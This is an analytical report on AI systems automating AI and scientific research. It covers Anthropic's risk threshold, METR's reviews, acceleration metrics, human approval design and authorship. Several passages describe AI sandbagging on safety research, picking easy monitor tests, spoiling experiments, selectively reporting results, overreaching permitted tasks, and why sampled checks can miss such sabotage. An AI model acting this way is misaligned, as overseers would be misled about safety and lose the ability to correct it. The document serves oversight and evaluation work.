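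An operator who wants to know how often its own AI scientist acts outside the assigned task has to check a random sample of runs, including some that raised no alert. It should give separate counts for runs that hit an obstacle, such as a time limit or a missing file, because an average over easy projects does little to predict the rate on a hard one.

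## Reporting on AI that does AI research

When an AI scientist studies AI, a better training method it finds this month, or an error it makes, may go into the model that does the research next month. AI companies already use their own models for this work, including unreleased ones, so outsiders know mainly what the companies report. Anthropic covers the subject in its Risk Reports, and METR has reviewed what the company wrote about it in February and August 2026.

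### Faster progress and spoiled research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes two dangers. One is that if AI systems make AI research much faster, governments may not recognise new abilities in areas such as weapons or cyberattacks in time to prepare for them.

Reviewers can fall behind as well. METR sent Anthropic its final review of the February report on 27 April, 20 days after Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review did not cover.

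The other danger is that a model with its own aims undermines the research it is given. Anthropic's list of ways this could happen starts with "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. Suppose a company asks a model to test a new monitor, and the model picks test cases that are a little too easy. Every line of the test code is correct, but the monitor scores well because the cases are easy, and the company relies on it.

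The February report counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings as part of this threat. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. The narrower definition makes it easier to study a model's motives, but it leaves out the most common failures in AI-written papers, such as a number taken from the wrong experiment. A wrong number in a safety test misleads the company even if the error was unintentional.

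### Anthropic's threshold

The company's scaling policy sets a threshold for automated research. It concerns AI that could either take over the work of the best large research teams or "dramatically accelerate" it, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, which it finds easier to measure and which could bring on the other dangers quickly. Under the version in force since July 2026, it will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

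- its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs;
- it observes or expects AI abilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The earlier rate is the pace of progress without significant help from AI. The new rate has to be double what the company would expect without that help, and also double the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models.

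Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a company's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each normally triple in a year, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, equivalent to a $9^2 = 81$-fold increase. Anthropic adds that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

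The July revision settled how to treat a case in which progress from other sources slows by half and AI assistance makes up the difference. Progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue unchanged. That makes sense if the purpose is to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without ever reaching the threshold.

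Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it had already revised the definition in April. Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but he thinks it should be much harder for companies to change a threshold they are about to reach.

### The argument of February 2026

In the February report, Anthropic considered catastrophe at least plausible once AI could do nearly everything that people do to advance research in key fields. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not at or very close to that point in AI research, which it used as an early indicator for other fields because it understood AI research best. It therefore concluded that the risk was low for the time being and rated it "very low", without separately examining how staff used the model or how the model behaved.

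Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher to show that the model could not do the work of the company's research staff. This is a cautious comparison, since a model that can't replace a beginner can't replace the whole staff. But it was difficult to prove that Opus 4.6 fell short even of a beginner.

The tests no longer helped much. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems. On one internal set of research tasks, it scored at or near the maximum on most of them. On another, which included small versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had done, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher, so this result did not rule it out. The company also compared its successive models and found fairly steady progress, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

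Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff on whether better tools were more than 50% likely to turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff said that the model couldn't manage an ambiguous, week-long task and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

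### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) focuses on this survey. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, which is not very low, the published result would have been the same. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

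The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the company's next safety level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both could lead people to understate the model's abilities. Based on its own trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

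Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with those who had given the reassuring answer, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

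One of the five never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". In fact, 15 people said the model was unlikely to meet the threshold, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say. METR removed the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The largest gap in Anthropic's argument was that it claimed only that the model could not fully automate research, and a better survey would not have fixed this. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction, and that this could speed up progress enormously. METR marked its position as "uncertain" on whether the lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low. It also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research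 as an early indicator of progress in fields such as biology.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report to go on. Some of the evidence that persuaded it did not exist when Anthropic published that report. Later events supported Anthropic's conclusion, but the evidence Anthropic had based it on could not establish it.

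METR worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto and removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

### The August report and what followed

The August report covers the models Anthropic was using on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic raised its risk rating for automated research from very low to low. It also raised its rating for misalignment to low, citing that summer's cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as saying it was less confident about Model 2 because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

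Anthropic offered a harder test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, less than the 54.8% of Mythos Preview, even though the test leaves out tasks that Mythos Preview does reliably. Mythos 5 may have scored lower because the test measures something narrower than research ability, or because the scores are noisy. CoBench also doesn't test whether a model would notice a problem that nobody had identified.

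The company also addressed acceleration short of full automation, which METR had identified as a gap in February. It believed that AI was making its research faster, but not yet twice as fast. It described the threshold as an early warning of a much more extreme possibility, in which a year's progress would be equivalent to having between a thousand and ten billion times more computing power. It also looked at other fields, sometimes on thin evidence. For example, its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interview.

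METR disagreed about the threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, accepted that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

The review came with a much larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of it to AI. People still controlled the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

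The interval includes 2, so these scores alone can't show whether the rate had doubled. The uncertainty is also larger than it looks if the scores rise in step with the compounding progress in the policy's example. In that case, 1.9 times the usual rate would turn a ninefold yearly gain into about 65-fold, with an interval from 27-fold to about 470-fold.

The result depended on access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have seen one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The internal models' scores made that interpretation much harder to defend. A legal report that covers only released models would therefore miss much of the evidence.

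Anthropic changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its stock market listing. Anthropic said in an earlier amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in one on 10 November that it had met it.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's Risk Report | The risk is very low |
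| August | Anthropic's Risk Report | The risk is low, and research is not yet twice as fast |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 | The risk is low, and the model's effect on the pace of research is in line with current trends |
| 5 November | METR's review and assessment | Progress is about twice as fast, and the July models may already have crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
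| 10 November | Anthropic's stock market filing | The company has met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expects |

The last two entries are consistent because, as Zinner notes, one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The difference could affect whether a heavily redacted Risk Report needs outside review. Review is required if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. If the company as a whole crosses the threshold but no single model does, someone could argue that only a request from the trust would make review compulsory. The policy should also tie the requirement to the pace of research.

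### What the indicators measure

Companies give several kinds of figures for how much AI contributes to their research. The figures differ widely because they measure different things:

| Indicator | Recent figure from Anthropic | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | Over 90% in September 2026 | The share of new code that Claude wrote | Who decided what the code should do, and whether it mattered |
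| Research "led" | 26% in August 2026 | The share of research work in which Claude took the lead, under human supervision | How much faster the work went |
| Staff surveys | About 12 times as productive | What people believe about their own work | Errors of judgement, and delays elsewhere |
| Task tests | 62.8% on CoBench | Success on a fixed set of problems | Work with no known answer |
| Overall speed | 1.9 times the earlier rate | How quickly new models improve on benchmarks | The cause of the change |

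The figure for code comes from the company's filing of 2 November, which Life.ru summarises in *ИИ начал помогать создавать собственных преемников*. A model could write nearly all of a company's code while people still make every important decision.

The 26% figure comes closer to measuring control of the research. Anthropic reported it in September 2026 and put the figure for February at under 1%. It acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. The 26% also appears in Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

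A share of the work can't be read as a speed. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a project takes 100 days and AI does 26 days of that work ten times faster, those 26 days shrink to 2.6 and the other 74 stay the same. The project then takes 76.6 days, which is only about 1.3 times faster. Even if the 26 days of work took no time, the project would be 1.35 times faster.

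If AI instead does 80 days of the work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. The other 20 days now make up most of that time, and they limit the speed-up to a factor of five however fast the AI becomes. To double the speed of the project, AI would have to do about 56% of the work ten times faster.

The formula assumes that people do the steps one after another and that the shares refer to time. Anthropic's 26% may not translate directly into days, and a model that leads a project doesn't necessarily finish it ten times sooner. Researchers may also run many more experiments when each one takes less work, which could improve the results without shortening the project.

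Still, the calculation helps explain how staff can report such large gains while overall progress rises much less. METR asked employees informally, in Slack polls and interviews, about the most capable internal model. On average, they thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If a 12-fold gain applied to about 52% of the work and the rest didn't change, all the work together would go 1.9 times faster. The unchanged part could be waiting for training runs or deciding what to try. The staff may also be wrong about the 12-fold gain, as METR's doubts about the February survey would suggest.

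A single indicator is easy to misread. Overall speed is the most direct one, but a change in it stands out from the noise only after several generations of models. Anthropic has acknowledged in its filing that it did not always notice in time that its own research was accelerating. METR had recommended in its spring review that the company track earlier signs, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research.

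### Company claims and outside checks

OpenAI made a similar claim about its own research in *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026. It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. An operator would want to know whether people were, for example, approving purchases or rescuing failed experiments.

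Outside researchers have tested whether agents can also handle less well-defined questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

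Two projects are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would fail at both about one time in twenty. The authors had worked on the same questions themselves, so they knew the subject extremely well but may have preferred their own approach. Opus 4.8 is also older than the models Anthropic now uses internally. Even so, the study tests whether an expert would accept the finished research, which the share of code written doesn't measure.

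The result fits Anthropic's statement in June that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at choosing goals. The result also doesn't contradict METR's finding of faster progress, because people at Anthropic still choose most of the goals. An AI that is good at engineering but has poor judgement can speed up the work of good researchers even if it fails at research on its own.

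### Who can check safety research done by AI

In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that, at the threshold for automated research, AI systems will do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic calls for very high standards of evidence from that point on, and it now says it has met the threshold.

AI already does some of the checking. Claude models monitor other Claude models at Anthropic, and Opus 4.8 reviews code changes. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's own review of the section on misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude warned in that review that Anthropic's measures of good behaviour may stop being reliable once training has been shaped around them. This useful criticism shows that a model can find weaknesses in its maker's argument. A lack of criticism on some other point would be much weaker evidence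 that the point is sound, because a model with the flaw in question might overlook it or leave it out.

Some safety research is fairly easy to check even if nobody trusts the system that did it. If an AI scientist designs a monitor, people can plant faults that the AI scientist has never seen and count how many the monitor catches. A finding that a model has no hidden aims is much harder to check, because nobody knows the right answer. The checker has to judge whether the AI scientist looked in the right places, which takes the kind of research judgement the checker would be relying on the AI for.

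Rerunning a small random sample of experiments can easily miss the spoiled ones when there are few of them. Suppose an AI scientist runs 200 safety experiments and spoils four. If people rerun ten at random, the chance of including a spoiled one is only about 19%, and they would have to rerun 32 to make it better than even. The odds improve if they choose the experiments that most affect the company's decisions, since the AI would have the most reason to spoil those.

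Outside reviewers with access to the records are a stronger safeguard, but the public may see little of the evidence they relied on. In its November assessment, METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

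Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers speed up their own research. That concern is serious, since evidence of how a company doubled its pace could show others how to do the same. It is also a convenient reason for a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. A second group of reviewers with the same access could at least show whether other people would interpret it the same way.

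## Which decisions stay with people

Many safeguards in a risk report end with a person reading something and making a decision. The protection this gives depends on when the system asks for the decision, what it shows the person, and how many other requests are waiting.

Two commercial AI scientists show how the decisions left to people can change. Luo and colleagues report that in Carl, the Autoscience Institute's system, and Zochi, from the company Intology, an expert had to verify the output before the system moved from ideas to experiments, before it moved from experiments to writing, and when the paper was finished. In an announcement reproduced in *zochi publishes a paper*, Intology described a newer Zochi that works without people except while preparing the manuscript, when they mostly make figures, format citations and fix small errors. *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl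 just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* (Buntz, 2025) reports a similar claim by Autoscience, that a later paper by Carl needed only minor edits to citations and formatting.

### Where to put the approval points

An operator can ask for approval at every stage, ask only for listed high-risk steps, or leave all review until the run is over.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Main cost | What gets through |
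|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at every stage | The ideas, then the results, then the draft | Several expert readings per project, and idle time while the system waits | Actions in the middle of a stage, and attempts missing from the summary |
| Approval for listed steps | One proposed action at a time, often with little context | Keeping the list up to date, and frequent interruptions | Steps nobody listed, and harmful combinations of permitted steps |
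| Review after the run | The finished paper, and the trace if the operator kept it | One long review, and wasted work if an early step was wrong | Accidents, leaks and anything else that nobody can undo |

Checking an agent's work before it finishes can save time overall. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on multi-step computer tasks and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.54% faster on average with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. In a smaller preliminary study, people who found a mistake at the end usually read through the history to find its cause, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything that followed.

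The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose a project has three stages, the idea, the experiments and the paper, which take four days each and each have a 20% chance of a serious mistake. If a check always catches the mistake and the second attempt always succeeds, checking after every stage leads to an average of 2.4 days of repeated work. Checking only at the end raises the average to about 4.2 days, because a bad idea means redoing the experiments and the paper too. The operator has to decide whether saving 1.8 days is worth two extra expert reviews.

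*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which the operator sorts listed actions by how much damage they could do and whether anybody could undo them. The software then allows some actions, blocks others, and sends the rest to a person for approval. For example, an AI scientist might be allowed to read papers, blocked from editing its own monitor, and required to get approval before ordering a chemical or submitting a manuscript.

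The person also has to understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the effect was not clear from the request (a few cases involved both). A command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows every command the script contains. A request to "run protocol 14" in a laboratory would have the same problem.

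An AI system can cause some failures without special permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. Similarly, an AI scientist can report only the best of 20 results without taking any step on the list.

### How well people supervise

The closest comparison of these designs used everyday tasks instead of research. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the assigned task.

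One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had escalated, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

| | Every action | Escalated by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
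| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even the people who saw every action let about 40% of the overreaching ones through, in a session of less than three minutes. The participants who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but the experiment can't establish that. Their "never" rules automatically blocked 31 overreaching actions. An operator's list of high-risk steps should therefore include some that are always refused.

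These results call for some caution. Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with its own rules, so the assignment was not fully random. The difference between that group and the second group was also not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the overreach was arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group let the assistant do.

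Fatigue probably makes supervision worse in longer sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's programming tool approve 97% of its permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Tests with dangerous commands are better evidence. According to Hyrax, a blog that relays the company's figures, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 937, or 89%.

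Anthropic concludes that automated review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The company was testing its own product, and the figures leave out false alarms. Still, the gap is so large that it would take a lot of false alarms to make the human reviewers look better.

The same blog reports that users reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but people evidently read plans more closely than single commands. This favours asking a scientist to approve an experimental plan over asking 50 times about its parts. Approval is only a protection if the agent follows the plan, so the software has to check that it does.

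*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising automated work erodes the skills that supervision requires. It builds on the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they agree more readily if they see the suggestion before forming their own view.

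The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses. A laboratory could also have reviewers write down the result they expect before they see the AI scientist's. Mitchell and colleagues draw mostly on other kinds of automation, so it is still unclear how quickly a human scientist's judgement declines from reviewing AI-written research.

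Approvals given by habit can cause problems later if the software learns from them. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. A system that used those clicks to predict what its user wants would relax its checks when the user had only been tired or rushed.

Some evidence suggests that experience helps people oversee agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. Interrupting is probably a better use of an expert's attention than answering every approval request, but it requires someone to be watching, and people rarely watch overnight runs.

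### The hours that review takes

Attention is also limited by the number of experts. Assume, for illustration, that an expert needs eight hours to check one manuscript. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts would take

$$722 \times 8 = 5{,}776 \text{ hours}$$

or about three working years for one person. Eight hours may be far too low for a difficult new proof. At 40 hours each, the job would take about 15 years. Computer-checked proofs reduce the work, and so would reading only one main result from each of the 372 families, which would take about 19 months at eight hours each.

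Sharing the work among 100 mathematicians would reduce it to about 58 hours each, but only if each manuscript went to somebody who knew the subject. For a specialised result, there may be only a few such people, and they have their own research to do.

A steady flow of papers is harder to handle than a single batch. If an AI scientist finishes ten papers a week, and its only reviewer has 20 hours a week and needs eight hours per paper, the reviewer can check two and a half. After a year, 390 papers are waiting. The operator then has to slow the system down, publish papers nobody has checked, or let software choose which ones a person reads. Slowing down seems the safest choice when a false result could hurt someone. In other cases, letting software choose can work if the reviewer also reads a random sample of the papers it passed over.

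### Whether science needs full autonomy

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their classification of risks, argues that safeguards should come before more capable and independent systems. Their best argument is that supervision gets harder as systems improve. In chemical design, they write, agents already outperform most non-experts, so an ordinary user may not recognise a dangerous step. An agent may not understand the risks of its tools either, and a malicious user can ask it for harmless-looking components one at a time.

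Besides human supervision, Tang and colleagues want models that recognise risks better and controls on tools that take account of what happens in the laboratory. Those controls can work when nobody is paying attention, which helps answer the objection that adding supervision may achieve little because people supervise poorly. A more difficult objection is that developers can't perfect safeguards for autonomous systems without running some of those systems. Simulations and sealed computing environments allow part of that testing, though they can't reproduce every laboratory accident.

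Mohammad Hosseini, a researcher at Northwestern University, doubts that science needs autonomous systems in the first place. Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, answers three arguments for them:

- Faster discovery improves health only if the research serves human values and people can evaluate and trust the results.
- Claims of lower costs often leave out supervision, environmental damage and work that has to be redone.
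- Climate change is urgent, but people already know enough to act, and what they need is policy and conservation.

The point about costs is the strongest. A paper that costs a few dollars to generate isn't cheap if checking it takes eight hours of expert time. His climate argument is less convincing as a general case, because better policy won't produce a treatment for a disease that has none.

Hosseini would replace "humans in the loop" with "AI in the loop", where software verifies and strengthens research that people do. This suits the strengths of each, since software can compare numbers with a log without the mistakes that boredom causes in people. Scientists could still rely too much on the software and stop looking for errors it misses.

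Developers expect autonomy to speed up science and produce more of it. Eliot Cowan, a co-founder of Autoscience, told Undark that the goal is to make research more efficient and increase its scale. Intology says Zochi usually validates a method within hours and completes a paper within days, using fixed test data. Sakana AI expects human scientists to adapt and "move up the food chain".

The case for moving people from routine checks to senior work is strongest where automatic checks can keep improving but human attention can't. Anthropic's classifier, for example, stopped 89% of dangerous commands. But deciding whether a command is dangerous is a much narrower job than deciding whether a finding is true, or whether anyone should have asked the question. The move also requires people with enough experience to do the senior work. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research*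 summarises an essay warning that automating routine tasks could weaken the training of future scientists, who learn judgement partly by doing those tasks.

Disagreement over which decisions should stay with people is easier to settle for a particular project than for science as a whole. If a run uses only public data in a sealed environment and somebody can easily repeat it, reviewing it afterwards is usually enough. If it could injure someone, use up rare samples or send information outside, a person should approve the step first. People should also choose the research question and decide whether to publish, because other people bear the consequences of both decisions.

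### Why an AI scientist can't be an author

Whoever makes those decisions also needs to answer for them. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026), a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, argues that an AI system can't answer for decisions and so should not be an author, or even be called an "AI scientist".

They distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, the child caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is responsible. Only a moral agent can be morally responsible, and they define a moral agent as someone who understands a duty and has an internal motivation to act on it. They think current AI systems have neither, but acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower bar and that future systems might qualify.

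One objection is that an AI system might do so much of the work that no person has contributed enough to be an author. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should then contribute more, preferably from the start. Failing that, somebody could audit the data or reproduce an experiment. An audit is worth doing even if nobody needs it to qualify as an author.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that AI systems can't answer for papers but denies that scientific authorship requires this. Current practice partly supports him, since a statistician on a large medical paper often can't answer for the laboratory work. He suggests that journals could drop the requirement, keep it and substantially change their practices, or ask authors to take responsibility only for their own intellectual contribution. Resnik and colleagues reply that someone has to be accountable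 when data turn out to be false. Limiting each author's responsibility to part of the paper works for the statistician because a colleague can answer for the laboratory work. If an AI scientist did that work, someone still has to take responsibility for it.

Resnik and colleagues give the human authors three duties. The first is to oversee the system throughout, as they would a graduate student who will make mistakes. The second is to disclose what it did and give its name, model and version. The third is to answer for the research after publication, which includes sharing data, correcting errors and responding to accusations of misconduct. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to do research with AI without reviewing the output, and US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct for reckless behaviour. They also concede that such a case would be unprecedented, and that institutions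 need guidance on how to tell recklessness from negligence.

Many journals already have rules on the first two points. *Use of AI by Authors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), tells journals to require authors to disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, and bars AI tools from authorship. *AI and authorship*, a set of journal norms from September 2026, also asks for the provider, the dates of use and the tasks involved. Human authors must check the citations, data, code and conclusions.

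Conferences have sometimes made special arrangements. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that the workshop test of The AI Scientist had the cooperation of both the workshop's organisers and the leadership of ICLR, the host conference. These rules and arrangements depend on authors' honesty, because journals and conferences usually lack reliable tools for detecting AI-written papers, according to Scientific American.

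### What signing for a result can mean

Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, describes authorship as less about writing the text than about authorising the paper as a fair representation of the evidence. This definition is useful for machine-written papers, but it assumes that the author knows the evidence. At one line a second, reading a million-line trace would take 278 hours, or about seven working weeks. Almost nobody will do this for one paper, so a signature that implies complete checking will usually be false.

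A person can honestly sign a paper without having read all the work behind it, by vouching for particular checks and accepting a duty to investigate and correct whatever later proves wrong, including in the parts nobody read. The signer might write: "I repeated the main experiment, recalculated the four headline results and read 50 randomly chosen log entries. I have not read the remaining code." Financial auditors similarly test a sample of transactions before signing an opinion, while the company's managers remain responsible for the accounts.

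Accepting responsibility means little unless the signer can see the trace, has enough time to use it, and can stop publication. Otherwise, the signer takes the blame for decisions they didn't make. The Hastings Center mentions a possible new role, the AI-validation specialist, who could do the checks well. But the scientist who chose the question and submitted the paper should still sign for those decisions.

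### What to record about human involvement

A general label for the degree of autonomy isn't enough. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* proposes four levels of AI contribution: tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer. Zochi would be hard to place. Intology says that people took part only in preparing the manuscript, while Scientific American reports that they also verified results before submission and communicated with reviewers. The risk report should instead list the decisions:

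| Decision | What to record |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question, data and tools | Who chose them, and which alternatives the system proposed |
| Approving a stage or step | What the person saw, how long they took, and whether they approved, changed or refused it |
| Stopping or restarting a run | Who had the power to do so, and when they used it |
| Selecting papers to publish | How many the system produced, and who picked among them |
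| Signing the result | Which parts each person checked, and which parts nobody checked |

The results of tests with planted faults belong here too. An entry might read: "In 40 runs, the system made 620 requests. Two chemists approved 598, changed 14 and refused eight, taking a median of 11 seconds per request. We planted 20 faults. The chemists caught seven of the ten in the first hour of a session and two of the ten after that." Readers could see that approvals after the first hour offered little protection, and the operator could fix that by shortening the sessions.
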